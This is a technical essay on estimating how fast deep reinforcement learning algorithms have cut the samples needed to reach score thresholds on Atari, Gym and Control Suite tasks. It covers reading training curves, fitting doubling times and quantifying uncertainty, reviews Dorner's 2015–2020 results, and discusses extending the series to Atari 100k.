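The position of the crossing still has to be converted to environment steps, which for Atari usually means dividing frames by four. A useful check is to convert the right-hand end of the axis too and compare it with the amount of training the paper describes. If the paper mentions a million steps but the axis ends at 500,000, the axis may well show decisions, each of which the software repeated for two steps.

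Plots that look alike can also have different axes. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training simulated robots, plots each learning curve once against computing time and once against environment steps, and only the second version gives S. For some tasks, 1,024 copies of the simulator run in parallel, so the agent collects 1,024 samples each time all the copies advance by one step. Counting this as one step would make S about a thousand times too small.

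Sometimes the researcher has to guess the unit. On one plot in the paper on SUNRISE, a 2020 algorithm that combines several agents, the results for a task called Finger Spin looked several orders of magnitude better than any before. Dorner assumed that the axis was in thousands of steps, as on the paper's other plots of Control Suite tasks. Reading the axis literally would also have contradicted the paper's own final results, and the paper mentioned no such breakthrough. The contradiction is the most convincing reason for the assumption. It would be risky to reject a result merely because it is far ahead of the record, since a real breakthrough would be too.

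Comparing versions of a paper can also help. The axes in the main comparison for CURL, which learns from camera images, were unclear, so Dorner used another figure from the same paper. The authors had relabelled that figure's axes after the first version but changed nothing else in it, and Dorner used the new labels.

Dorner converts episodes to steps at 1,000 steps per episode. When episodes can end early, as on Hopper, this gives only an upper bound on S, and the value should be labeled as one in the dataset.

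Some algorithms also take random actions before they start learning, and it isn't always clear whether the plot includes these steps. Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment from images, begins with 5,000 random steps. Dorner assumed that the published curves included these steps. Dreamer never reached any of the thresholds in under 200,000 steps, so a wrong assumption would change S by 2.5% at most. For Dreaming, a similar algorithm that reached some thresholds after about 60,000 steps, the error could be around 8%, but Dreaming never held a record.

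The 10,000 steps that may be missing from SLAC's early curves are a bigger concern, because a fixed number of missing steps matters more the faster an algorithm learns. If S were 40,000, adding them would raise it by a quarter. But when Dorner added them, the doubling times barely changed. Most doubts about units can be checked the same way, by calculating the result under both readings and investigating further only if the difference matters.

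### Two papers, two curves

Papers often plot older algorithms for comparison, so the same algorithm can have several published curves, and these may not match. The clearest case in Dorner's data is PlaNet, which plans its actions using a learned model. In the original PlaNet paper, 95% of the results on the Control Suite's cheetah task are above roughly 600 points from about 1,000 episodes (a million steps) onwards. In the Dreamer paper, PlaNet's average on the same task stays below 524 points for all five million steps.

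The underlying results in the two papers must be different, because the gap can't be explained by the first paper plotting medians and the second plotting means. Scores on this task can't be negative, so if 95% of the results are at least 600, the mean is at least 0.95 × 600 = 570. Dorner used a third curve, from the SLAC paper, because most other papers report means and the original PlaNet paper doesn't. This makes the value more comparable with theirs, but it doesn't show which of the other two curves is right.

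When several published curves are available, a researcher could easily pick the one that happens to fit the trend, so it helps to set an order of preference in advance. For example, the original paper can come first unless it reports a different statistic or uses a different protocol. The other curves should stay in the dataset for a second calculation.

### Results known only as bounds

Some curves don't give a value of S at all, but still limit what it can be. Statisticians call such results censored.

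| What the plot shows | What to record |
|---|---|
| The curve is still below the threshold when the run ends at 1 million steps | S is more than 1 million |
| The curve is already above the threshold at the first readable point, 20,000 steps | S is at most 20,000 |
| The vertical axis starts above the threshold, and the curve enters the plot at 50,000 steps | S is at most 50,000 |

Dorner left out results like those in the last two rows, although some of them might have been records. Recording a bound on the number of samples keeps such results in the dataset.

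If a plot doesn't show where a curve crosses one threshold, a higher threshold can provide an upper bound. An agent can't reach 600 points before it reaches 400, at least on a continuous curve, so if the crossing at 600 is readable, its value is an upper bound on S at 400. The SUNRISE plot for Walker Walk, a Control Suite task, didn't show scores as low as 400. Dorner excluded only that threshold, so a higher one could have provided a bound.

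A bound is often enough to settle whether a result belongs in the best-so-far series. If the current record is 80,000 steps and a new algorithm needs at most 50,000, it has set a record, even though its exact S is unknown. If it needs more than 100,000, it hasn't. If the bound is at most 120,000, it might have, and the researcher should build the series twice, once with S at the upper limit and once with the lowest plausible value. (Zero won't do as the lowest value, because the trend is exponential and zero has no logarithm. The length of the warm-up phase, or of a single episode, is a more sensible minimum.)

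If an algorithm is still below the threshold after twice as many samples as the record, it hasn't set a new one. But an Atari 100k agent stops training after 400,000 frames. If the record for reaching DQN's score is tens of millions of frames, and the agent hasn't reached that score when it stops, we can't tell whether it would have beaten the record with more training. It would be wrong to record this as a failure or to extend the curve by eye.

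Run logs allow another measure for algorithms that succeed only some of the time. Hansen and colleagues simulate restarting after each failure by drawing runs at random until one succeeds and adding up their steps. Suppose three runs reach the threshold after 400,000, 500,000 and 600,000 steps, and two stop at a million without reaching it. The successful runs average 500,000 steps, but all five together used 3.5 million steps for three successes, or about 1.17 million per success. The second figure is closer to the number of steps a user would need. It depends on when the failed runs stopped, however, so it should go in a separate column and not replace an S taken from an averaged curve.

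## Fitting a doubling time and its uncertainty

Once each result has a date and a value of S, the researcher can estimate how fast the best published S is falling. A doubling time expresses this rate as one number, assuming that the record shrinks by the same proportion every month. Going from 200 million frames to 100 million would then take as long as going from 2 million to 1 million. On a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, this decline is a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

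### The formula

Let *t* be the publication date in months and *y* the base-2 logarithm of the best S published so far. Least-squares regression fits the line *y* = *a* + *b*·*t*, with slope

*b* = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²,

where *t̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over the data points. If the record is improving, *b* is negative. Each halving of S lowers *y* by 1, and the line falls by 1 every −1/*b* months. Sample efficiency is 1/S, so it doubles when S halves, and

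doubling time = −1 / *b*.

Because the regression uses the logarithm of S, it minimizes proportional errors. If it used S itself, a 10% error at 200 million frames would count as much as an 80% error at 25 million, and the early papers would largely determine the result.

Here is an invented dataset of six papers, with S in millions of frames.

| Month | S in this paper | Best so far | log2 of best so far |
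|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 7.64 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 6.64 |
| 20 | 120 | 100 | 6.64 |
| 30 | 40 | 40 | 5.32 |
| 42 | 60 | 40 | 5.32 |
| 48 | 25 | 25 | 4.64 |

The papers at months 20 and 42 don't beat the record, so the record keeps its earlier value in those months. The numerator is −98.9 and the denominator is 1,661, so the slope is −0.0595 and the doubling time is 16.8 months. As a rough check, the record fell from 200 to 25 in 48 months, which is three halvings, or one every 16 months.

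### Three ways to fit the same record

This calculation included a data point for every paper, whether or not the paper set a record, and treated each one as a measurement of the state of the art on its date. Dorner's main estimates use this per-publication fit.

Dorner also tried a records-only fit, which drops every paper that didn't set a record. In the example, that leaves months 0, 12, 30 and 48, and the doubling time is 15.9 months.

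The remaining variant is a continuous fit. It treats the record as a step function, flat between records and dropping at each new one, and fits the line to the whole function. Every month then has equal weight, however many papers came out in it. For a window of *T* months, the slope is

*b* = (12 / *T*³) · Σ (*y* on the plateau) · (length of the plateau) · (midpoint of the plateau − *T*/2).

The example has three plateaus in its 48 months, and the sum is

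7.64 · 12 · (−18) + 6.64 · 18 · (−3) + 5.32 · 18 · 15 = −573.

Multiplying by 12/48³ gives a slope of −0.0622 and a doubling time of 16.1 months. The last record does not affect this figure, because the window closes on the day it appears. If that record had been 5 million frames instead of 25 million, the continuous fit would still give 16.1 months.

The three results are close because the records came at fairly regular intervals. Now suppose two more papers appear, at months 60 and 72, but neither sets a record, and the continuous fit runs to month 72.

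| Fit | Up to month 48 | Up to month 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-publication | 16.8 months | 22.9 months |
| Records-only | 15.9 months | 15.9 months |
| Continuous | 16.1 months | 19.6 months |

The records-only fit doesn't reflect the stagnation, because it still uses the same four data points. It would still give 15.9 months if nobody set another record for ten years. The estimated trend would slow only once a new record arrived after the long gap. The per-publication fit does respond to stagnation, as long as people keep publishing, but it depends on when papers that set no record happened to come out and on how many of them the search found. The continuous fit avoids this problem, but it requires an end date. The least arbitrary choice is the day the search for papers ended.

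Dorner's results for Atari, with C51's score as the threshold, show how far apart the three fits can be.

| Fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Per-publication | 17.8 months |
| Records-only | 1.2 months |
| Continuous, to 18 November 2019 | 25.6 months |
| Continuous, to 10 August 2020 | 42.6 months |

(The table's caption puts the earlier end date in 2018. This must be a slip, because the data include LASER, an algorithm from September 2019.)

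The record changed only once in three years. The records-only fit is therefore a line through two points close together in time, and it leaves out the long wait that followed. The continuous fit includes the wait, so its result depends heavily on where the window ends. If the record drops just once in a window of *T* months, by *h* halvings, *a* months after the start, the doubling time is *T*³ / (6*ha*(*T* − *a*)) months. For an early drop, this grows roughly with the square of *T*. Counting from C51's release in July 2017, the two windows are about 28 and 37 months long. The extra nine months brought no new record and raised the doubling time by 17 months, a factor of 1.66. This is close to the square of 37/28, which is 1.75.

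I wouldn't call any of these four numbers the rate of progress at C51's score.

The data contain one large improvement followed by a long wait, which a doubling time describes poorly. At DQN's score, where the record changed more often, the same four calculations give between 8.2 and 12.2 months. Dorner found that the choice of fit usually mattered less than the choice of task and score, so a wide spread between the fits is a useful sign that a series contains too few records.

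### Why the usual error bars are too narrow

Regression software reports a confidence interval for the slope, and applying −1/*b* to its two ends gives limits on the doubling time. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses this method for a range of AI trends, including the computation used to train frontier models, for which it gives a doubling time of 5.3 months and a 95% interval of 5.1 to 5.5. For the invented dataset, the same method gives an interval of 12 to 26 months.

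The method assumes that each data point has its own independent error, which isn't true of a best-so-far series. In the example, months 12 and 20 contain the same measurement, and so do months 30 and 42. Suppose three more papers had come out alongside each of the six without setting a record. The trend line would be the same, but the interval would narrow to 15–19 months, because the software would count 24 independent data points when the line still depended on the same four records.

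In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) compared two models of falling technology costs. The first is a fixed trend line with yearly deviations that don't affect later years. The second is a random walk with drift, where each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so deviations accumulate. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. It also seems closer to how algorithms improve, since researchers build on the current best one.

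Under a random walk, the estimated rate depends only on the first and last values, which gives a doubling time of 16 months for the invented dataset. But the 95% interval is much wider, running from a doubling time of 7 months to no progress at all if the size of the random shocks is estimated from the same six points. This is too pessimistic, because a random walk allows values to get worse, which is impossible for a record. Still, it suggests that the range of 12 to 26 months is narrow largely because it assumes independent errors.

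Records also tend to come in bursts. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studied nine fields, including AI (385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms). In all nine, the more attempts had passed since the last record, the more additional attempts it took on average to set the next one. As a result, the number of records varied much more between tasks than it would if records were independent events. A short series may cover little more than one burst or plateau, so its doubling time can be far from the long-run value.

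Some of the decline in a best-so-far series may be due to luck. According to the paper *Records in a changing world*, *n* independent results from an unchanging distribution set 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* records on average. Dorner's data include 13 algorithms with usable Atari curves, which would set an average of 3.2 records, counting the first. If S varied by a factor of two (one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale), the best of the 13 would on average be 1.7 halvings below the first, even without progress.

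### How much one wrong value can do

A value of S that is too high usually does little damage because a better paper soon replaces it, but one that is too low can remain the record for years. Suppose the month-12 paper plots agent steps, and the researcher mistakes them for frames and enters 25 million instead of 100 million. No later paper in the example beats that. The records-only doubling time drops from 15.9 months to 4.0, while the per-publication doubling time rises from 16.8 to 21.9. Dorner suggests that an outlier of this kind might explain the poor fit at C51's score.

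The estimated doubling time also depends heavily on the first value. The record in the example halves three times in 48 months, which gives a doubling time of 16 months. If the first paper had needed 400 million frames, there would be four halvings and a doubling time of 12 months. If it had needed 100 million, there would be two halvings and a doubling time of 24 months. Some fits are more sensitive to the first value than others.

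| Method | First S = 400 million | First S = 200 million | First S = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last values only | 12.0 months | 16.0 months | 24.0 months |
| Per-publication | 13.4 months | 16.8 months | 22.6 months |
| Records-only | 12.5 months | 15.9 months | 23.9 months |
| Continuous | 11.7 months | 16.1 months | 25.8 months |

The continuous fit is the most sensitive here because the first value stands for a whole year at the edge of the window. In Dorner's analysis of the image-based Control Suite tasks, the continuous fit gave the shortest doubling times for most tasks because it put a lot of weight on improvements over D4PG, an early and weak algorithm. An error of this size can occur even if the plots are read correctly, because an early algorithm may need far fewer samples if someone tunes it for sample efficiency, as the retuned versions of Rainbow showed.

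### Better estimates of the uncertainty

The simplest check is to leave out one paper at a time, rebuild the best-so-far series and fit the line again. In the example, the per-publication estimate ranges from 15.7 to 19.3 months. Removing the month-30 paper has the largest effect, and it makes the month-42 paper, which needed 60 million frames, a record.

This shows which papers matter most, but the range isn't a confidence interval. For example, *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how good AI systems are at experimental research, repeated its analysis under different assumptions, and the median doubling time for one measure stayed between 11.9 and 14.7 months. Randomly resampling the data gave a wider range, with 80% of the results between 9.5 and 22.3 months.

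For a best-so-far series, the researcher resamples papers, because resampling the points of the finished series would again treat repeated values as separate evidence. The researcher draws as many papers as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, then rebuilds the series from those papers and fits the line. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the slopes gives an interval. In the example, one possible draw contains the month-12 paper twice and omits the month-30 paper, which gives a doubling time of 20.0 months.

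Resampling should keep all results from one paper together. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how fast the computation needed to train a language model to a given level was falling. Some papers contributed more than ten models to their data, so they kept at most three per paper. They estimated a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. In a separate analysis, they estimated the correlation between models from the same paper at about 0.45 and resampled whole papers, which gave an interval of 2.9 to 13.8 months.

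Resampling is less reliable when the quantity of interest is a record, because no draw can contain a better result than the best one published. With six papers, about a third of the draws leave that result out. *Counterexamples to the Bootstrap*, a set of university notes, uses the largest value in a sample as a standard case in which ordinary resampling gives the wrong distribution. The smallest value has the same problem, so the interval is only a rough guide. Some draws may also contain no improvement, which makes the doubling time infinite, so it is safer to calculate the interval for the slope and then convert its ends to doubling times.

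Reading errors can go into the same procedure. In each repetition, the researcher replaces every S with a random value from its plausible range before rebuilding the series. A result known only as a bound gets a value from the range the bound allows. If each reading in the example had an independent standard error of 10%, this would add an error of only about one month to the doubling time. Confusing steps with frames is a much bigger danger than clicking a few pixels off. Errors that several readings share should move together. A mistake about the Rainbow paper's axis, for example, would affect all seven of the curves that Dorner took from it. (If every reading in the series were wrong by the same factor, the slope wouldn't change at all.)

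A joint model helps when each task has only a few records. It gives every task its own starting level and slope, but assumes that the slopes come from a common distribution. This pulls the estimate for a task with few records closer to the average, while a task with many records mostly keeps its own estimate. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, used a model of this type to predict how much each new world record in video game speedrunning would improve on the last. The joint model had an average error of 3.29% when fitted to only the first three records in each category. Separate models for each category had an average error of 3.54%, although they could use every record up to the one they were predicting. When the joint model was fitted to the first 20 records, the two errors were practically equal.

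For sample efficiency, a joint model could pull an extreme figure like 1.2 months at C51's score towards the results at other thresholds. But thresholds on one task aren't independent, because their values of S come from the same training curves. Tasks aren't independent either, because many papers report results on several of them. An interval for the average slope should therefore come from resampling papers across all tasks at once. The model also can't correct a bias that affects every task, such as growing interest in saving samples.

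Dorner used none of these four methods and reported no intervals. The paper compares different fits, tasks and thresholds, and recalculates the results with the steps that may be missing for SLAC. These checks are useful, but they don't measure how much any one doubling time might change with a different set of papers.

### When an exponential is the wrong shape

Any interval for the slope assumes that the trend is a straight line on the logarithmic plot. Records in other fields often go unbroken for long periods. According to AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical trends, the land speed record had plateaus of 12, 24 and 27 years between 1909 and 1997. By contrast, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that improvements tended to be small and formed a fairly smooth curve on a scale of years. An exponential can be a good summary if the series is long enough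 to contain many steps. If most of the decline comes from one or two jumps, the doubling time mainly reflects the size of those jumps and the length of the observation period.

The rate can also change. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose by 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning, and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. A single line through both periods would give the wrong rate for each. However, adding a bend to the line never makes the fit worse, and choosing the bend's date after seeing the data can improve the fit further, so a better fit alone is a weak reason to add one. A known event at that date, such as the first paper to use a new type of algorithm, is a better reason.

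Sample counts also have a floor, since no agent can learn a complicated task from a single step, and a simple extrapolation of some of Dorner's trends soon gets there. A curve with a floor *F* has the form

S = *F* + (S₀ − *F*) · 2^(−*t*/*D*),

where S₀ is the starting value and *D* is the time in which the part above the floor halves. Suppose S starts at 200 million frames, the floor is 20 million, and *D* is 12 months. With one reading a year, S is 200, 110, 65, 42.5 and 31.25 million. A straight line through the logarithms of these five values explains 98% of their variation and gives a doubling time of 17.8 months. By month 96, the line predicts 4.4 million frames, but the true value is 20.7 million. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that the exponential will continue.

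A short series may not show whether growth is exponential or has begun to slow, as a recent dispute about AI capabilities illustrates. The evaluation group METR had found exponential growth in the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI systems complete half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 of METR's data points and concluded that growth could have passed its fastest point in June 2025. The curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But the paper measured errors in task length itself, whereas METR had fitted its logarithm, so the comparison favoured the S-shaped curve. The paper acknowledged that the two fits weren't directly comparable and that the data couldn't rule out either shape. A plot in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*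 (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) shows that METR's series kept rising exponentially until it ended in May 2026.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and so equal steps on a logarithmic scale. Successive halvings of the number of samples needed may also differ in difficulty. The first might require only more training on stored experience, while later ones require new ideas.

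Fitting the line to the earlier results and checking how well it predicts the later ones is a better test than closeness of fit. Farmer and Lafond did this for 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. In the invented dataset, a per-publication fit to the first four papers gives a doubling time of 13.9 months. It predicts a record of 18.8 million frames at month 48, but the actual record is 25 million. At month 72, it predicts 5.7 million, but the record is still 25 million if the two extra papers don't set a new one. One failure could be bad luck, so the test works best with many tasks. If the predicted frame counts are too low for most tasks, progress has slowed, and the doubling time from the full series will be too short for the most recent years.

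## The rates measured for 2015 to 2020

Dorner used the per-publication fit to estimate 26 doubling times, one for each combination of task and score threshold. They range from 3.7 to 24 months.

| Domain | Task | Score thresholds | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 57 | Median of 57 games | DQN; Double DQN; Dueling DQN; C51 | 10.8; 9.9; 15.4; 17.8 |
| Gym, from body state | Humanoid | 2,000; 6,000 | 6.5; 4.8 |
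| | HalfCheetah | 2,000; 6,000 | 8.8; 7.3 |
| | Walker2d | 1,000; 3,000 | 14.6; 10.9 |
| | Ant (four legs) | 1,000; 3,000 | 16.4; 11.6 |
| | Hopper | 1,000; 3,000 | 24.0; 8.0 |
| Control Suite, from images | Walker Walk | 400; 600; 800 | 4.5; 3.9; 3.8 |
| | Ball in Cup Catch | 400; 600; 800 | 4.0; 3.9; 3.8 |
| | Finger Spin | 400; 600; 800 | 4.0; 4.1; 4.3 |
| | Cheetah Run | 400; 600; 800 | 3.7; 8.5; 9.2 |

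Dorner calculates the Atari doubling times from 13 algorithms and rounds them to 11, 10, 15 and 18 months. The gym doubling times come from 21 papers and average 11 months, and the Control Suite doubling times come from 12 papers and average 5 months. Not every paper covers every task, but most of the 26 series have more than ten data points. For comparison, Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. Only three of Dorner's 26 doubling times are longer than 16 months.

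*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) provides a rough check on the Atari figure. Its agent matched DQN's final score after 7 million frames, while DQN had trained for 200 million. If DQN needed all 200 million to reach that score, S halved 4.8 times in the 32 months between the two papers, or once every 6.6 months. Dorner's halving time of 10.8 months is longer partly because the record stopped improving in 2018, while the data continue into 2019. The record might have kept improving if Dorner had found a training curve for MuZero, whose sample-efficient version was far ahead of its rivals at 200 million frames.

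On all five gym tasks, progress was faster at the higher threshold. This may be because the first algorithm to reach a high score often does so only after a very long run, which leaves more room for later algorithms to improve. Missing data could also contribute, because Dorner had to leave out possible records at the lower threshold on HalfCheetah and Ant. The pattern on Atari is roughly the opposite. The series for C51's score begins only in 2017, so the period without new records after 2018 makes up much more of it.

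The Control Suite figures are the least secure because they cover at most two and a half years, from the benchmark's release in January 2018 to the summer of 2020. The series also start from D4PG, a weak baseline, and many of the later papers explicitly aimed to save samples. Agents that learned from images began far behind those that received the body's state directly, so some of the rapid progress may have come from closing that gap, a gain that can't be repeated.

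### More frames and higher scores

The largest projects used more and more samples over this period, even as the best algorithms needed fewer to match earlier scores. Frames per game rose 450-fold, from 200 million for DQN in 2015 to 90 billion for DeepMind's Agent57 in 2020, doubling about every 7 months. Faster, parallel simulation made this growth practical. DQN's training took 9.5 days, whereas MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game, processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours with 40 of Google's TPU chips per game. MuZero therefore processed 1,900 times as many frames per second as DQN.

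The final increase in frames improved results on the hardest games but did not raise the median score. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that its agent beat the human score on 51 of the 57 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion on Skiing, where the reward comes only at the end of the run. Agent57's median human-normalized score was 1,933%. MuZero had already reached 2,041% with less than a quarter of the frames (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that a later agent beat the human score on all 57 games within 390 million frames.

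Dorner also measured how fast the best median score rose. It doubled every 12 months with no limit on frames, and every 23 months with 200 million frames. Since progress was about half as fast with the fixed number of frames, Dorner suggests that roughly half of the overall progress came from using more samples. The other half would then come from better algorithms and more computation.

That division could easily change, because both trend lines are based on few records. Comparing only the first and last scores gives a different answer. DQN scored 79% in February 2015. By November 2019, the best unrestricted score was MuZero's 2,041%, which is 4.7 doublings higher. The best score at 200 million frames was 731%, by a version called MuZero Reanalyze, which is 3.2 doublings above DQN. Progress at 200 million frames therefore makes up 68% of the total, and about a third is attributed to extra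 samples. A month earlier, before the MuZero paper, the best scores were 1,921% and 431%, and the same calculation would have attributed 47% to extra samples, so that one paper changed the answer by 15 percentage points.

The value of extra samples depends on the algorithm, so a more precise ratio wouldn't solve the problem. Dorner thought it unclear from DQN's training curve whether billions of frames would have improved its score at all. R2D2, a 2018 agent that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once, reached 1,921% with 37.5 billion frames. Part of the gain comes from the algorithm and the samples together if only the newer algorithms can use that much experience.

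*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) addresses a similar difficulty with image classifiers. Its model is nonlinear, so the credit can't be divided by comparing coefficients. Instead, the paper averages each factor's contribution over all six orders in which improvements in algorithms, computation and data could be introduced (a Shapley decomposition). Doing this for Atari would require running old algorithms with new budgets. At its original speed, DQN would need about two and a half years per game to process MuZero's 20 billion frames.

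The progress at 200 million frames also came partly from extra computation. Schrittwieser and colleagues had MuZero Reanalyze draw 2.0 training samples from each state instead of 0.1, and rerun its search on old positions with the latest network. Both changes use more computation per frame. By contrast, little of Rainbow's lead over DQN comes from extra computation. Hessel and colleagues ran each agent on a single graphics processor, and the time for a full run differed by less than 20% between agents. The mix of algorithmic progress and computation therefore varies from record to record, which can't be seen from a single figure of one half.

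### The frontier of score against frames

Plotting score against frames avoids picking a single score threshold or frame budget. An algorithm is on the frontier, also called the Pareto front, if no other algorithm scores at least as well with fewer frames. When a new algorithm improves the frontier, the plot shows whether the gain is in short training runs, long ones or both.

Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, used frontiers to describe AI progress more generally. Their Atari example plots score against computation, which they often had to estimate because only three of the 20 systems had complete figures. They drew straight lines between neighbouring points on the frontier, reasoning that training one algorithm on half the games and another on the rest would give an average score and average computation halfway between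 those of the two algorithms. This argument doesn't apply to Dorner's plot, which uses the median, so only the points on that plot represent results that somebody achieved.

Dorner's frontier hardly moved in 2016. C51 came more than a year and a half after Dueling DQN, and Hessel and colleagues list a median score of 164% for C51, compared with 151% for Dueling DQN. Rainbow reached 223% only three months after C51. In 2018, R2D2 and Ape-X, which both collect experience in parallel, extended the frontier to tens of billions of frames. In 2019, the frontier also advanced at low frame counts, mostly through retuned versions of Rainbow. (Below 10 million frames, the scores are medians over 26 games instead of 57, so the two ends of the plot aren't strictly comparable.) In 2020, up to the summer, the only visible progress was again at low frame counts.

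Dorner suggests the lull may have occurred because researchers had used up the easy improvements in 2015 and needed a new idea. C51's distributional approach provided one in 2017, and other researchers quickly refined it and combined it with older methods.

This explanation fits the dates, but an experiment by Hessel and colleagues suggests a different cause for some of the savings. Rainbow combines six extensions of DQN, and they retrained it six times, leaving out a different extension each time. Without distributional learning, the agent did as well as the full agent for the first 40 million frames and then fell behind. The full agent had passed DQN's final score at 7 million frames, so distributional learning can't explain why Rainbow reached that score so early, although it did help with higher scores. The two extensions that mattered most were prioritized replay, from 2015, and multi-step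 targets, from 1988, and removing either one hurt scores early in training. Much of the 2017 reduction in the frames needed to reach DQN's score therefore seems to have come from combining ideas that were already available during the lull.

### How the record-setting algorithms saved samples

Both of these parts help an off-policy agent learn more from the steps it has stored. Prioritized replay selects a step more often if the network's last prediction for it was far off, since there is probably more to learn from it. Multi-step targets use several real rewards before relying on the network's own estimate. Rainbow looks three steps ahead, so its target in the ordinary, non-distributional form would be

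*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + γ³ · max Q(*s*₃, *a*),

where *s*₃ is the situation after three steps. A reward can then affect the estimate for a situation three steps earlier in one update instead of three. An agent can also simply make more updates per step. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025), the researchers describe the choice of replay ratio as a trade-off between samples and computation, with its own frontier for each score.

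A second Q-network corrects an upward bias in the standard target. Suppose two actions are both worth 10 points, and the network's estimate for each is equally likely to be 9 or 11. The higher estimate is 11 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 10.5. The network then learns from targets that are too high, and the agent can waste experience on actions it overrates. Double DQN uses one network to choose the action and another to estimate its value. If their errors are independent, the average in this example is the correct 10.

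In continuous control, TD3 uses the lower of two networks' estimates for the same action, as the pseudocode in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) shows. The lower estimate would average 9.5 here, so TD3 underestimates somewhat in order to avoid favoring overrated actions. The benefit of reducing overestimation depends on the rest of the algorithm. Removing double Q-learning from Rainbow made little difference to the median score, possibly because Rainbow already limits its value estimates to between −10 and 10.

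Better exploration saves samples by helping the agent learn more from each action it tries. DQN takes a random action with a fixed probability, however much it has learned about the situation. Noisy networks add random noise to the network's weights and learn how strong the noise should be during training. The agent can then become more predictable in familiar situations while it keeps experimenting in others. In Rainbow, noisy networks improved performance a lot on several games and reduced it slightly on others. SAC, one of the strongest algorithms for robot tasks, instead rewards the policy for staying unpredictable, which discourages it from settling too early on one way of moving.

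Learned models let an agent practise without using real samples, but small prediction errors add up over a long simulated run. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced MBPO, an algorithm that keeps simulated runs short. It picks a real state from the replay buffer, uses the model to simulate a few steps from there, and trains SAC on the results. Many simulated runs can start from one real state, and they also show what the current policy would do there. MBPO needed fewer samples than earlier model-based algorithms and matched the final scores of the best model-free ones. To do this, it made 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as SAC, according to *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020).

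On the image-based tasks, much of the progress came from algorithms learning more quickly how to interpret images. Rewards alone give the network little guidance about which pixels matter, so several algorithms add an auxiliary loss, a second training goal that uses information in the images. One variant of SAC learns to compress each image and reconstruct it. SLAC learns a compact description of the scene from which it can predict what comes next.

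A slightly shifted or cropped picture still shows the same situation, so image augmentation gives the agent several training examples from one real observation. DrQ trains its value network to give similar estimates for several altered copies of one frame, and CURL trains its network to form similar internal descriptions of them.

### Quoting one number

S falls by a factor of 2.8 in three years if the doubling time is 24 months, and by a factor of about 850 if it is 3.7 months. Even for Hopper alone, the two thresholds give three-year factors of 2.8 and 23.

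The average doubling time over all 26 results depends on how it is calculated. The plain mean is 8.6 months and the median is 7.7. Averaging within each domain first, so that all three count equally, gives 9.9. The plain mean is lower because 12 of the 26 results come from the Control Suite, which has the shortest record. Averaging doubling times also gives slow tasks more weight than averaging rates does. For the gym tasks, the mean doubling time is 11.3 months, but the mean rate of 1.3 doublings per year corresponds to 9.2 months.

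None of these averages describes a typical task in deep reinforcement learning, because Dorner chose the tasks for their popularity and the thresholds for convenience. A doubling time is more informative when quoted with its task, threshold and period, such as "11 months for DQN's median score on Atari 57, 2015 to 2019". Someone who needs to summarize the whole study can give the range of about 4 to 24 months. That range is only a loose guide for a new task, since Dorner expected more variation if the study had included other kinds of problems, such as games with hard-to-find rewards.

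## Extending the record from 2020 to 2026

A search for an update of Dorner's series found only the original paper. An update may still exist, but the results published since 2020 would make one hard to produce. Dorner asked researchers to report how many samples their algorithms needed to reach scores used in earlier papers. Atari researchers who care about samples have mostly reported the score after a fixed budget instead, using 100,000 steps on each of the 26 games of Atari 100k. A new series therefore has to start from scores and work back to S where the training curves allow it.

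### Joining Atari 57 to Atari 100k

Scores on 26 games can't show whether an agent has matched DQN's median over 57. The median of 57 scores is the 29th highest, so an agent matches DQN's median if at least 29 of its scores are at or above it, and falls short if at least 29 are below it. With 26 games, neither count can reach 29. Assuming that the new agents would do equally well on the other 31 games would overstate their performance, because Kaiser and colleagues kept only games on which SimPLe or Rainbow made early progress.

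Recalculating the old results on the 26 games is more promising, but it requires a curve or log for every game. At each point on the horizontal axis, the researcher reads the old agent's 26 scores, normalizes them and takes their median, which gives a new training curve for the smaller suite. DQN's score at the end of its new curve can then serve as the threshold for both old and new agents. Finding the crossing for each game and taking the median of the 26 crossings would instead measure how long it takes until half the games have passed their own thresholds. The old and new runs would also have to follow the same evaluation rules.

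### Recovering S from a 100,000-step curve

Within Atari 100k, an earlier agent's final score is a convenient threshold because that agent's S is about 100,000 steps. SPR, a 2020 agent that learns to predict its own internal description of future screens, finished with a median human-normalized score of 41.5%. EfficientZero, a more sample-efficient version of MuZero, finished with 109.0% in October 2021, about 15 months later. If EfficientZero's median rose in a straight line from zero, it passed SPR's final score after 38,000 steps. That would be a 2.6-fold reduction in steps and a doubling time of 10.8 months.

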